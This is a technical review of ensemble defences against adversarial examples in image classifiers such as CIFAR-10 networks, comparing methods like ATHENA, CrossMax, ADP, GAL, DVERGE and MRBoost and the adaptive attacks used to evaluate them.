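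They suggested adding a detector, which caught 89.8% of the white-box attacks on MNIST, but those attacks were not designed to fool it. They had adapted the detector from the one that He and colleagues found easiest to get past.

The jump from 7% to 72% fits how majority votes work, since extra members help only while most of them are right. *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (2017) reports a similar reversal for a CIFAR-10 network that adds random noise inside its layers and combines the answers from many noisy runs. Fifty runs were about 8 points more accurate than one under weak attacks, but less accurate than one once the average distortion passed 0.93.

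### Numbers or lost information?

In *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*, Liao, Fang and colleagues (2020) analysed the MNIST version of ATHENA and classed 14 of its 72 alterations as reversible. These are shifts, flips and rotations, which only move pixels, so an attacker can compute noise on the altered picture and then move the noise back. The other 58, such as compression and blurring, permanently remove information.

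They first built an ensemble from the 14 reversible members and designed two adaptive attacks for it. One finds the member whose adversarial images fool the most other members, then attacks only that member. Images made against one member using PGD with a budget of 0.3 fooled another about 60% of the time on average. The rate was 77% for images made against a member whose input digits were all shifted up and to the left. Attacking this member alone cut majority-vote accuracy from 99.7% to 16.7%.

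The other attack computes noise against each member that still classifies the input correctly, then averages the noise, giving more weight to members whose noise transfers well. This attack also reduced the vote's accuracy to 16.7%, with changes to the input about half as large.

A low transfer rate turned out to be poor evidence that an ensemble was safe. DeepFool, a minimum-norm attack, makes changes so specific to one network that on average only 1% to 4% of them fooled the other members. When Liao and colleagues used it against one member at a time, the accuracy of the majority vote stayed above 99%. When they combined DeepFool's changes for all the members, accuracy fell to 16%.

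Liao and colleagues tested whether a larger ensemble was more robust by adding irreversible members to the original 14 in batches, up to 56. The first batch raised accuracy by less than ten points under FGSM and PGD, and later batches added very little. Ensembles made only of irreversible members kept about 50% accuracy under PGD, and again extra members made little difference. They conclude that most of the robustness comes from the lost information and that the number of members is not a key factor.

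The test of ensemble size was weaker than the other two. The adaptive attacks need to reverse each alteration, so for the irreversible members the researchers used noise from an undefended network outside the ensemble. The 50% is therefore an upper estimate, and the experiment does not show how the larger ensembles would hold up under an adaptive attack. The result still weakens the case for ATHENA, because adding members did little even against an attacker who knew nothing of the defence. The irreversible members' advantage may not be real, because He and colleagues had already bypassed colour reduction, which is also irreversible.

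### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

Four years later, *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) introduced a more elaborate design, an ensemble inside a single network. It scored about as well as the best adversarially trained models without any adversarial training.

The network receives four versions of each picture at different resolutions. For a CIFAR image, these are 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels wide. They are enlarged to the same size and stacked, so the input has twelve colour channels instead of three. Each version also gets random noise, a random shift of up to three pixels and small random changes in contrast and colour. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea from the human eye, which constantly makes small movements and sees most of a scene at low resolution.

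The ensemble's members are the network's own layers. A deep network processes a picture in stages, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a small linear classifier to predict the class from each stage of a ResNet152, a common image network. When they attacked the network's final answer, only the classifiers on the last few layers were also fooled, while most of the earlier ones still predicted the right class. Attacks on early or middle layers also tended to affect only nearby layers. However, these tests measured only whether an attack on one layer transferred to the others, and the experience with DeepFool shows how much can change when an attacker targets all the members together.

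They combine the layers with a rule of their own called CrossMax. It borrows from the Vickrey auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid and so gains nothing by exaggerating. CrossMax has three steps:

1. From each member's logits, subtract that member's highest logit.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any member now gives the class.
3. Take the median score for each class, and answer with the class whose median is highest.

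The three members from the cat example earlier, with a third class added, show how it works:

| | Cat | Dog | Frog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1, logits | 2 | 0 | −3 |
| Member 2, logits | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Member 3 (fooled), logits | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Member 1, after step 1 | 0 | −2 | −5 |
| Member 2, after step 1 | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| Member 3, after step 1 | −8 | 0 | −8 |
| Member 1, after step 2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
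| Member 2, after step 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Member 3, after step 2 | −8 | 0 | −5 |
| Median | 0 | −1 | −2 |

Averaging the logits would give "dog", but CrossMax gives "cat", and would do so even if the fooled member's logit for "dog" were 800 instead of 8. The second step is meant to favour classes that score consistently across members. Here it changes only the frog column, because "frog" is the only class that no member ranks first. When the members are layers, Fort and Lakshminarayanan use the third-highest score instead of the median.

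They tested the subtractions on ten separately trained ResNet18 networks at a budget of 4/255. The plain median kept 4% accuracy and the full rule kept 22%. Accuracy was zero with the two subtractions in the opposite order.

The complete defence was tested against AutoAttack, a standard suite of automated attacks, with perturbations of up to 8/255. One network with its layers combined kept 53% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 46% on CIFAR-100. Three such networks, also combined by CrossMax, kept 72% and 48%. The best adversarially trained models on a public leaderboard scored 74% and 43%. The CIFAR-10 results come from only 128 test images, so the 72% has a margin of error of about eight points either way.

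### Why the first test was misled

In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) then designed attacks for this defence. In their corrected results, accuracy at 8/255 falls from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. They attribute the earlier, higher figures to gradient masking, which they trace to the defence's randomness and the way it combines its layers.

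The randomness is the simpler problem, because an attacker can average the gradient over many draws of the noise and shifts, though this takes more computation.

With CrossMax, an attacker can make progress that doesn't show in the output. In the example, suppose a small change to the picture raises member 1's logit for "dog" from 0 to 0.5. Member 1 is now closer to the wrong answer, but all three medians are unchanged, so the gradient doesn't steer PGD towards that change. The dog median depends only on member 2, and once member 2's logit has moved far enough, another member becomes the median and the attack has to shift that member's logit too. Fort and Lakshminarayanan saw this moving target as a strength. It does make the search harder, but the harmful changes still exist, and an attacker can look for them with a smoother rule, such as an average, and then check the result against CrossMax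 itself.

They had considered gradient masking and thought it very unlikely. Their attacks also produced noise that looked like the target class, which suggested that the gradients were informative. Zhang and colleagues call this evidence perhaps even more convincing than the benchmark scores. Evidently, gradients can be good enough to produce a recognisable shape but still too poor to find most of the changes that would fool the model.

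AutoAttack can miss weaknesses in an ensemble. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, 2025) describes a randomised ensemble of CIFAR-10 networks that had 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255. An adaptive attack with the same perturbation limit reduced its accuracy to 18.2%.

### The critics' own error

The first version of the re-evaluation, from November 2024, wrongly reported accuracy close to zero. The attack ran PGD for up to 20 rounds. The code limited the change in each round to 8/255, but measured it from the image at the start of that round instead of from the original. A red value of 120 could therefore rise to 128 in the first round and 136 in the second. Fort found the mistake in December while trying to reproduce the attack. One of the attacked images differed from its original by 83/255, about ten times the stated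 limit, and 20 rounds could in principle reach 160/255. Jie Zhang agreed after looking at the code, and Florian Tramèr, the senior author, apologised publicly two days later. Comparing the finished images with the originals would have revealed the mistake.

Fort (2025) replied in January with *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, before the corrected figures came out in February. According to Fort, Zhang and colleagues had attacked a small demonstration version of the defence. Fort ran properly bounded adaptive attacks on a stronger version, which used all 54 layers of a ResNet152, and measured a little over 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a result he calls preliminary. This is less than half of what AutoAttack had indicated, and it is an upper estimate because a stronger attack could lower it further. The defence appears to be somewhat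 more robust than the first re-evaluation suggested, but the claim that it matches the best adversarially trained models has not held up.

Fort also questions whether every successful attack should count against the defence. In a lecture in November 2024, Fort showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of classes to choose from. Most people made the same mistakes as the model, taking a house for a road and the sea for a mountain. If a perturbation of 8/255 is sometimes enough to change what people see, then a classifier that changes its answer in those cases is arguably not wrong, and the usual scoring underrates the defence. Two hand-picked images and a restricted choice of answers are weak evidence for this. CIFAR images are also so small that many are hard to recognise even without an attack. A proper test would show people a random sample of the successful attacks, along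 with the original images, and count how often their answers change.

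## Can models be trained to fail on different perturbations?

Meng and colleagues varied ATHENA's members but did not train them to avoid each other's weaknesses. Diversity training does this with a loss that is lower when the members differ. Researchers have applied it to the members' wrong answers, to their gradients and to the perturbations that fool them. At small perturbation budgets, the best of these methods clearly helps, especially with more members. At the usual budget of 8/255, it gives almost no protection against an attacker who can see the members.

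### Different wrong answers

Members have to agree on the right answer, but they can disagree about which wrong answer is the next most likely. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, used this freedom in a method called adaptive diversity promoting (ADP). It trains all the members together to minimise

Σᵢ Lᵢ − α · H(p̄) − β · log D

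The first term is the sum of the members' cross-entropy losses. H(p̄) is the entropy of their average prediction, which is larger when the probability is spread over more classes. D measures how much the members' probabilities for the wrong classes differ. To compute it, one removes the correct class from each member's probabilities, rescales each remaining vector to length one, and takes the determinant of the matrix of dot products between these vectors.

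For two members, D is 1 − c², where c is the cosine between their vectors. If both members predict "cat" and give all the remaining probability to "dog", c is 1 and D is 0. If one gives it all to "dog" and the other to "frog", D is 1. The hope is that a perturbation that changes the first member's prediction to "dog" will not do the same to the second.

The entropy term is necessary because D depends only on the relative probabilities of the wrong answers, not on how large those probabilities are. Pang and colleagues proved that without the entropy term, the best solution is for every member to give the correct class a probability of one, as in ordinary training.

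This definition of diversity also limits the size of the ensemble. Probabilities cannot be negative, so two members' vectors are perpendicular only if no wrong class receives probability from both. CIFAR-10 has nine wrong classes for each image, just about enough for eight members to divide between them. With ten or more members, D is always zero and its logarithm has no finite value. More seriously, D describes the members' answers on unaltered images and does not measure how far an attacker has to move an image to change those answers.

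### Different gradients

The gradient alignment loss (GAL), which *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* introduced, penalises members whose input gradients point the same way:

(1/M) Σᵢ Lᵢ + λ · log Σ exp( cos(∇Lₐ, ∇L_b) ), with the second sum over all pairs of members

The exponential gives the most weight to the most closely aligned pair. If three members have pairwise cosines of 0.8, 0 and 0, a small reduction in the 0.8 lowers the penalty 2.2 times as much as the same reduction in one of the zeros. The networks also need a modified activation function because the usual one, ReLU, fills the gradients with zeros and stalls training.

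The tests of GAL used ensembles of five members and only transfer attacks. For one type of CIFAR-10 network, GAL raised accuracy under the strongest of five attacks from 8.6% to 50.0% at ε = 0.03, but only from 3.2% to 11.7% at ε = 0.09.

A gradient describes the loss only very close to the image. Two members can have perpendicular gradients there and nearly parallel ones a short distance away. *TRS* (2021) makes this precise with an upper bound on the chance that a perturbation which turns one model's answer into a chosen wrong class does the same to another:

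P(transfer) ≤ (ξ₁ + ξ₂) / ( ℓ − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε² )

Here ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the models' average losses on ordinary images, and ℓ is the lowest loss either model has for the attacker's chosen class before the attack. B is the greatest length of the models' gradients, S is the highest cosine between the two models' gradients, and β is the fastest rate at which a gradient can change as the input changes. The budget ε is an ℓ2 distance.

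In an example with invented values, β affects the bound more than the angle between the gradients does. Let the two losses add up to 0.2, with ℓ = 4 and ε = B = 1. If β is 0.5, changing the gradients from parallel to perpendicular lowers the bound from 13% to 11%. If the gradients stay perpendicular but β increases to 2, the bound rises to 68%. Large perturbation budgets make the denominator negative, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

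The training method of the same name therefore combines two penalties for each pair of members:

λₐ · |cos(∇L₁, ∇L₂)| + λ_b · max over x̂ near x of ( ‖∇L₁(x̂)‖ + ‖∇L₂(x̂)‖ )

Because the first penalty uses the absolute value of the cosine, it is lowest when the gradients are perpendicular, rather than opposite. For the second penalty, PGD searches the neighbourhood of each image for the point where the gradients are longest, and training shortens them there. On CIFAR-10, at ε = 0.01 under 50-step PGD, the cosine penalty alone gave 0.0% accuracy. Adding a penalty on gradient length at the image itself raised this to 15.7%, and applying that penalty at the point found by the search raised it to 50.5%. At ε = 0.02, the full method had an accuracy of 15.1%.

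### Learning from each other's weaknesses

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, train each member on images that expose the weaknesses of the others. They build on the idea of non-robust features, which are patterns that help to predict the label but that an attacker can add or remove with faint noise. For each batch of images, the training works as follows:

1. Take two unrelated images, say a ship and a cat. For each member, use PGD to alter the ship, within a set budget, until one of that member's internal layers responds almost as it does to the cat. The picture still looks like a ship to people, but this member tends to classify it as a cat.
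2. Train all the other members to classify the altered picture as a ship.

Member i therefore minimises Σ Lᵢ(x′ⱼ, "ship") over all other members j, where x′ⱼ is the picture made against member j. Unlike in adversarial training, no member is trained on attacks against itself, so each can keep its non-robust features as long as the others rely on different ones. This preserves accuracy on ordinary images, where DVERGE ensembles scored 91% to 92%, compared with 77% to 79% for adversarially trained ensembles of the same small networks.

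The method separates the members' weaknesses. In a three-member ensemble at ε = 0.03, only 3% to 6% of the attacks that fooled one member also fooled another. With ADP the figure was 60% to 70%, and with GAL two of the three members shared more than 80% of their adversarial images.

### Three, five and eight members

*Ensemble-in-One* (Cai, Ning and colleagues, 2023) compares the results of these methods on CIFAR-10. All the ensembles average the probabilities of ResNet-20 networks, which are small image classifiers. The transfer attacks are generated using undefended ensembles.

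| Method | Transfer attack, ε = 0.03 (3 / 5 / 8 members) | White-box attack, ε = 0.01 (3 / 5 / 8 members) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0% / 0.0% / 0.0% | 1.5% / 2.1% / 3.2% |
| ADP | 0.0% / 0.0% / 0.0% | 9.6% / 11.8% / 12.0% |
| GAL | 39.7% / 32.4% / 22.4% | 11.4% / 31.7% / 37.0% |
| DVERGE | 53.2% / 57.2% / 63.6% | 40.0% / 48.9% / 57.9% |

The white-box budget is about a third of the usual 8/255, while the transfer budget is close to 8/255. Only DVERGE improves substantially in both tests when the ensemble has more members.

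GAL becomes less robust to transfer attacks as the ensemble grows. This may be because its penalty has a fixed total weight divided among all pairs of members, so each pair is penalised less when there are 28 pairs (eight members) than when there are 3 (three members). Accuracy on ordinary images rose from 88% to 92% between those two sizes, which is consistent with a weaker penalty. However, a weaker penalty does not explain why white-box accuracy rose.

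DVERGE's gain from adding members depends on the perturbation budget used to make its training images. The three-member ensemble in the table used 0.07 and the larger ones used 0.05. With 0.05 throughout, adding members raises white-box accuracy from 32.3% to 57.9%, a gain of about 26 points. With 0.07 throughout, accuracy rises from 40.0% to 52.4%, or about 12 points. Training with the larger budget sometimes failed to give the members different weaknesses. In one five-member ensemble, 79% of the attacks on one member also fooled a particular other member.

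The transfer results also assume that the attacker does not know about the defence. When Yang and colleagues instead computed the attacks on separately trained DVERGE ensembles, accuracy at ε = 0.03 was 24% with three members and 32% with eight, about half the earlier figures.

### What happens at larger budgets

Yang and colleagues measured white-box accuracy up to ε = 0.07, or about 18/255. The accuracy figures are averages over three training runs, so they differ slightly from those above.

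| Ensemble | No attack | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP, 8 members | 93.4% | 12.7% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| GAL, 8 members | 92.4% | 38.8% | 9.4% | 0.9% | 0% | 0% |
| DVERGE, 3 members | 91.3% | 37.4% | 10.2% | 2.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| DVERGE, 5 members | 91.9% | 47.7% | 19.0% | 5.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| DVERGE, 8 members | 91.1% | 56.5% | 26.3% | 10.7% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

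Increasing a DVERGE ensemble from three members to eight lets it keep the same accuracy against a perturbation budget about 1.5 to 1.6 times as large. The linear model gives a similar factor, 1.63, for averaging perpendicular members, but the match may be a coincidence because that model uses ℓ2 distances and these budgets are ℓ∞. Accuracy still collapses at larger budgets, and every ensemble in the table is below 1% by ε = 0.05.

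The three-member DVERGE ensemble kept 2.2% accuracy at ε = 0.03, even though hardly any attacks transferred between its members at that budget. As with the DeepFool attacks on ATHENA, separate weaknesses gave little protection once the attacker targeted all the members at once.

ADP's results also show a sign of gradient masking. With eight members at ε = 0.02, accuracy was 4.9% under white-box attack and 0.4% under transfer attack. A white-box attacker can also use the transferred images, so a good white-box attack should reduce accuracy at least as much as a transfer attack.

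### Attacks designed for ensembles

ADP had already failed a stronger test by then. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) greatly reduced the accuracy of thirteen defences from leading conferences, including ADP. Nearly all of the original papers had included attacks that they called adaptive. From the ADP case, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that evaluators should choose the attack algorithm and its settings more carefully, for example by running enough steps.

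*MORA* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2022) then introduced an attack for ensembles in general. It gives two reasons why PGD does poorly against these defences. One is the masking by overconfident predictions that Croce and Hein described. The other is that members trained to have different gradients can pull the attack in directions that partly cancel out.

MORA weights each member at every step by how much a small change in that member's lead for the correct class would change the ensemble's lead. Members that are already wrong get a weight of zero, so the attack stops targeting them. The attack follows a mixture of the weighted members' gradients and the ensemble's own, with the logits rescaled so that high confidence no longer hides the gradient.

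These are the white-box results at ε = 0.01, for ensembles that average probabilities:

| Method | 500 steps of PGD (3 / 5 / 8 members) | MORA (3 / 5 / 8 members) |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 6.0% / 7.1% / 9.2% | 0.3% / 0.7% / 1.3% |
| GAL | 8.1% / 37.6% / 53.4% | 0.5% / 16.1% / 27.4% |
| TRS | 14.0% / 15.9% / 18.0% | 7.6% / 12.5% / 15.6% |
| DVERGE | 44.5% / 54.6% / 59.1% | 25.3% / 39.5% / 55.6% |

ADP gives almost no protection, and GAL loses about half of what it had with eight members. The TRS figures are harder to interpret because Yu and colleagues had to train those ensembles themselves, and the ensembles were only about 70% accurate on ordinary images. Even plain PGD reduced their accuracy to far below the 50.5% that *TRS* reports, so the poor results may be partly due to the reproduction.

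Adding members to a DVERGE ensemble helps more against MORA, the stronger attack. Compared with the weaker attack, MORA lowers the eight-member ensemble's accuracy by less than four points and the three-member ensemble's by nineteen, so the gain from the extra five members doubles from 15 points to 30. Under MORA at larger budgets, the eight-member ensemble keeps only 16.9% accuracy at ε = 0.02 and 2.3% at 0.03.

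Yang and colleagues checked whether their PGD attack was strong enough by running it for 1,000 steps instead of 50, which lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points. The small drop showed that PGD had stopped making progress, but not that it had found most of the harmful perturbations.

### Fooling the average without fooling most members

Yu and colleagues found that their attack often beat an ensemble while most of its members were still right. With eight members, it was enough to fool about two if the ensemble averaged logits, or three if it averaged probabilities. Suppose three members classify a picture of a cat, and "dog" is the only alternative:

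| | Lead of "cat" in logits, before | After the attack | Probability of "cat", after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Member 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Member 3 | 3 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Average | 3 | −0.33 | 0.45 |

Members 1 and 2 still predict "cat", but with so little confidence that member 3 outweighs them. Both averages now give "dog", while a majority vote would give "cat". The attacker lowered every member's confidence in "cat" but needed to change only one member's prediction.

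Voting usually did worse than averaging under MORA. An eight-member DVERGE ensemble at ε = 0.01 kept 60.5% accuracy when it averaged logits, 55.6% when it averaged probabilities and 46.1% when it voted. A vote's weakness is that it ignores each model's confidence. If three models' leads for "cat" after an attack are 6, −0.2 and −0.2, "cat" loses the vote by two to one but easily wins under both kinds of averaging.

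Voting can look more robust than averaging logits under ordinary attacks. Yu and colleagues tested a three-member ensemble trained with both DVERGE and adversarial training at ε = 0.03. Under an earlier style of evaluation, accuracy was 59.1% with voting and 44.8% with averaged logits. The MORA attack reduced accuracy to 38.2% with voting and 42.6% with averaged logits. This makes it more likely that weak attacks explain part of the advantage Devvrit and colleagues found for voting, although their ensemble members were more varied.

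### The cost of adding members

Yang and colleagues trained ensembles of three members on one graphics card, which took 1 hour with ordinary training, 2 hours with ADP, 7.5 with GAL and 10.5 with DVERGE. Cai and colleagues report about 11 hours for three DVERGE members in their text but 13.5 in their table, which also lists 26.6 hours for five members and 49.3 for eight.

DVERGE describes its training computation as growing with the square of the number of members, because each member learns from all the others. The measured growth is slower. For an ensemble of M members, each batch needs about 10 × M passes through a network to make the altered images and M(M − 1) passes to train on them. That comes to 36 passes for three members and 136 for eight, a ratio of 3.8, which is close to the measured increase of 3.7 times. The training passes outnumber the passes that make the images only beyond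 about eleven members.

By a rough extrapolation, withstanding larger budgets would take much more training. If the budget an ensemble can withstand grows with the square root of M, as in the linear model, then keeping 56.5% accuracy at ε = 0.03 instead of 0.01 would take nine times as many members. Training those 72 members would take about 2,100 hours. Yang and colleagues adversarially trained three members in 11.5 hours, and that ensemble kept 48.2% accuracy at the same budget.

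### Many members inside one network

Cai and colleagues tried to get the benefit of a very large ensemble without the computation it requires. Their method, Ensemble-in-One, replaces each main layer of a network with two copies and picks one copy of each at random whenever an image passes through. A ResNet-20 has 19 such layers, which gives 2¹⁹, or 524,288, possible paths. Each training step trains three random paths on one another's weaknesses, as in DVERGE. Training took 10.9 hours. The developer then keeps only one path, so the finished model is no slower than an ordinary network.

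In the 2021 preprint, Cai and colleagues report that a single path kept 64.1% accuracy under transfer attack at ε = 0.03, about the same as eight DVERGE members. Under white-box attack at ε = 0.01, it kept 51.9%, somewhat less than the eight members. Combining three paths raised accuracy to 61.5% under white-box attack, but only to 65.9% under transfer attack. The paths share many of their weights, so attacks transfer between them much more often than between DVERGE members.

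In the published version, Cai and colleagues measured what each part of the method contributes. A single network trained only on adversarial images made against itself kept 69.8% accuracy under transfer attack at 8/255. Adding the random paths raised this to 70.3%, and having the paths learn from each other raised it to 75.4%. Most of the robustness therefore came from training on adversarial images, which does not require an ensemble. They used PGD and transfer attacks, so it remains unclear how these models would do against an attack designed for them.

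A later method, *LOTOS* (2024), makes the members differ by using orthogonality between their layers instead of their input gradients. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes other methods that train against a range of publicly available models, or that save time by generating training images with faster but weaker attacks. Training with weaker attacks may make a defence less robust. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences that added adversarial training to another technique were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training was too weak to find images that would fool the model.

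## How much does each extra adversarially trained model add?

Diversity training alone leaves almost no accuracy at a budget of 8/255, while a single adversarially trained network keeps about half. Combining several adversarially trained networks helps only a little on CIFAR-10. In two experiments that added networks step by step, the second raised accuracy at 8/255 by 1 to 8 points, and later ones added less than a point each.

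### Training the members together or apart

The simplest method is to train each member against attacks on itself and combine the members afterwards. Member i then minimises

average of [ L(y, pᵢ(x)) + ρ · L(y, pᵢ(x̃ᵢ)) ]

Here pᵢ is the member's list of class probabilities, x̃ᵢ is the image after an attack on that member alone, and ρ is the weight of attacked images relative to ordinary ones. Grefenstette and colleagues instead trained the ensemble as if it were one large network:

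average of [ L(y, p̄(x)) + ρ · L(y, p̄(x̃)) ]

Now p̄ is the mean of the members' probabilities, x̃ comes from an attack on that mean, and every update changes all the members.

In joint training, fixing one member's mistake reduces the loss less when another member already gets the example right, so the members can specialise. Suppose that on an attacked picture of a cat, one member gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. Raising the 0.1 to 0.11 lowers that member's own loss by about 0.095 but the joint loss by only 0.01.

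Grefenstette and colleagues compared the two methods at 8/255, using Wide ResNets, a common type of image network. During training they used a seven-step attack and set ρ to 1. These are the accuracies under PGD:

| Model | 20 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Two networks without adversarial training | 38% | 2% |
| One adversarially trained network | 45% | 44% |
| One of about twice the size | 47% | 47% |
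| Two trained separately | – | 47% |
| Two trained jointly | 52% | 52% |

Two separately trained networks did no better than one network of twice the size, but training them jointly added five points. The first row is another example of a short attack giving a misleading result.

Ensembles of two and four joint members both had 52% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Grefenstette and colleagues then ran a stronger attack on the four-member ensemble, using a loss based on logits and doubling the number of steps until accuracy stopped falling, at 49.7%. They reported no such attack on the two-member ensemble, so it is unclear whether the two extra members helped.

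They also tested each of the four members alone. Accuracy on ordinary images ranged from 49% to 79%, compared with 88% for the ensemble, and accuracy under attack ranged from 24% to 44%. The best member was about as robust as a network trained by itself, and the other three were worse. This fits the idea that joint training produces specialists. Grefenstette and colleagues suggest that each member is more confident on the images where it is robust, and so counts for more in the average on those images, but they did not test this. Such members would work poorly in a randomised ensemble, since one picked at random would get only 65% of ordinary images right.

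### Adding one member at a time

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting*, trained the members in sequence, with each new one concentrating on what the earlier ones got wrong. Their method, MRBoost, works with the margin of a vote, which is the share of members that choose the correct class minus the share that choose its closest rival. If three members out of five say "cat" and two say "dog", the margin is 0.2. MRBoost looks for the ensemble whose smallest margin, over all training images and all permitted perturbations, is as large as possible. In its ideal form it has three steps:

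1. Give equal weight to every combination of a training image, a wrong class and a permitted perturbation.
2. Train a new member to do as well as possible on the weighted combinations.
3. Increase the weight of the combinations that the members so far get wrong, and return to step 2.

Zhang and colleagues proved that the best such ensemble classifies every training image correctly under every permitted perturbation if and only if, for any weighting of the combinations, some network of the chosen type does at least slightly better than guessing. They also proved that no other boosting method can guarantee the same result under a weaker condition.

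This requirement is much weaker than requiring a network to resist attack by itself, because the weighting is fixed before anyone chooses the network. Members that each fail on more than half of images under direct attack could therefore still form a robust ensemble. The earlier calculation with independent members ruled this out because it used the same error rate for every member, whatever the others did.

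The theorem guarantees nothing for ensembles of practical size. After T rounds, it guarantees a smallest margin within 3 · |ln(nKV)| / √T of the best possible, where n is the number of training images, K the number of classes and V the volume of the permitted region. For CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, the logarithm is about −8,500. Margins only run from −1 to 1, so the guarantee rules nothing out until the ensemble has about 160 million members.

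The practical version makes do with five. For each batch of images, PGD attacks the combined logits of all the members so far, including the new one, and the trainer then updates only the new member. Each member starts from the weights of the one before. Zhang and colleagues also changed the loss, adding a term that pushes down the logits of the wrong classes. They used ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, and tested with 20-step PGD at 8/255:

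| Members | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.3% | 51.9% |
| 2 | 85.0% | 53.0% |
| 3 | 85.3% | 53.6% |
| 4 | 86.0% | 54.3% |
| 5 | 86.2% | 54.4% |

The four extra members raised accuracy under attack by 2.5 percentage points. The last one added 0.16 points, or 16 of the 10,000 test images. When each member started from random weights instead, the total gain was 2.3 points.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Grefenstette and colleagues. When the MRBoost team trained five ResNet-18s jointly with the usual loss, the ensemble scored 51.7%, slightly below the first row of the table. The new loss explains part of this, because a single ResNet-18 with the usual loss scored 51.0%. But joint training still gained less than a point for five times the computation, whereas Grefenstette and colleagues had gained eight points with two networks. Their single network started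 at 44%, which left more room to improve, while the single ResNet-18 was already about as robust as their joint pair.

### Why ordinary accuracy gains more

Boosting helped more on ordinary images, where accuracy rose by 4.8 points. A theorem in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (Deng and Mu, 2023) suggests a reason. Adversarial training makes a network's output change slowly as the image changes, so the network tends to give two very similar images the same answer. If the images belong to different classes, it gets one of them wrong.

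Two members can each classify one image of such a pair correctly. In Deng and Mu's example, the first member gives the correct class a probability of 0.90 on one image and 0.36 on the other, while the second gives it 0.37 and 0.89. With two classes, each member alone gets one image wrong, but the average probabilities are 0.635 and 0.625, so the ensemble gets both right.

Deng and Mu proved that two members make fewer errors on such pairs than one, on average, if each has at least a 42.5% chance of being right and is confident enough when it is right. The proof also assumes that the two members are independent. Deng and Mu checked the accuracy condition in six of their own ensembles, using images altered to fool the whole ensemble. In five of them, members were right between 46% and 51% of the time, which meets the condition. In the sixth, trained with ADP alone, the figure was 41.9%, just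 below the threshold. The theorem also treats the images as fixed, whereas an attacker who sees a second member can choose a new perturbation. The theorem therefore explains the gain on ordinary images better than it explains any gain in robust accuracy.

### Sharing out the attacks

Deng and Mu's interactive global adversarial training (iGAT) trains an existing ensemble further to encourage its members to compensate for each other's errors. PGD attacks the whole ensemble, and each attacked image is then used to train just one member. iGAT ranks the members by the probability they give to the correct class and picks one at random, with the chance of selection halving at each step down the ranking. With eight members, the top one gets the image about half the time and the bottom one gets it once in 255 times. When the ensemble is wrong, an added penalty discourages the members' most confident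 mistakes.

For an ensemble that began with ADP, iGAT's rule for assigning images, which builds on each member's strengths, gave 46.3% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. Random assignment gave 42.6%, and sending each image to the member that handles it worst gave 41.3%.

Deng and Mu also measured how accuracy falls as the budget grows. All the ensembles in this table have eight small ResNet-20 members, and the attack is AutoAttack on CIFAR-10:

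| Ensemble | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 | 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 71.9% | 59.5% | 47.3% | 35.5% | 25.0% |
| ADP with iGAT | 76.0% | 64.8% | 52.4% | 40.4% | 29.5% |
| DVERGE | 76.0% | 64.8% | 51.9% | 39.2% | 27.7% |
| DVERGE with iGAT | 76.2% | 65.1% | 52.5% | 39.5% | 28.6% |

Even without iGAT, these ensembles are far more robust than the eight-member versions that Yang and colleagues tested, whose accuracy under attack was 2.5% (ADP) and 10.7% (DVERGE) at nearly the same budget of 0.03. They are also less accurate on ordinary images, at 82% and 85% compared with 93% and 91%. They had probably already been trained on attacked images.

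### What the gains are worth in budget

In Deng and Mu's table, each extra 2/255 of perturbation budget lowers accuracy by 10 to 13 points, so a gain in accuracy can be expressed as a larger budget. iGAT raised ADP's accuracy at 8/255 by 4.9 points, so the improved ensemble does as well at about 8.9/255 as the original did at 8/255. For DVERGE the gain was 0.3 points, equivalent to only about 0.05/255 of extra budget.

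MRBoost's ensembles may lose accuracy at a different rate, but if the rate is similar, the 2.5 points from four extra networks would offset a budget increase of about half a colour level, from 8/255 to roughly 8.5/255, or about 6%. That is very little for five times the computation. In the linear model, averaging five perpendicular members would more than double the budget the ensemble can withstand. An increase of only 6% corresponds to a cosine of nearly 0.9 between members, and at that cosine even an unlimited number of members would increase the budget by only about 7%.

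These figures are rough because the linear model uses ℓ2 distances and the budgets are ℓ∞. But they agree with the evidence that adversarially trained networks share many of their weaknesses, and they suggest that a defender who expects a much stronger attacker cannot compensate by adding more networks of this kind. Training for a larger budget is another option, though it has its own drawbacks.

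### Would one larger network do better?

An ensemble of M members takes M times as much computation per image as one member, and the same computation could run a larger single network. In both experiments that added members, the ensemble beat a single network of about the same total size. The joint pair beat the network twice the size of one member by five points. MRBoost's five ResNet-18s scored 54.4%, while a single ResNet-152, which has slightly more weights than the five together, scored 52.3%.

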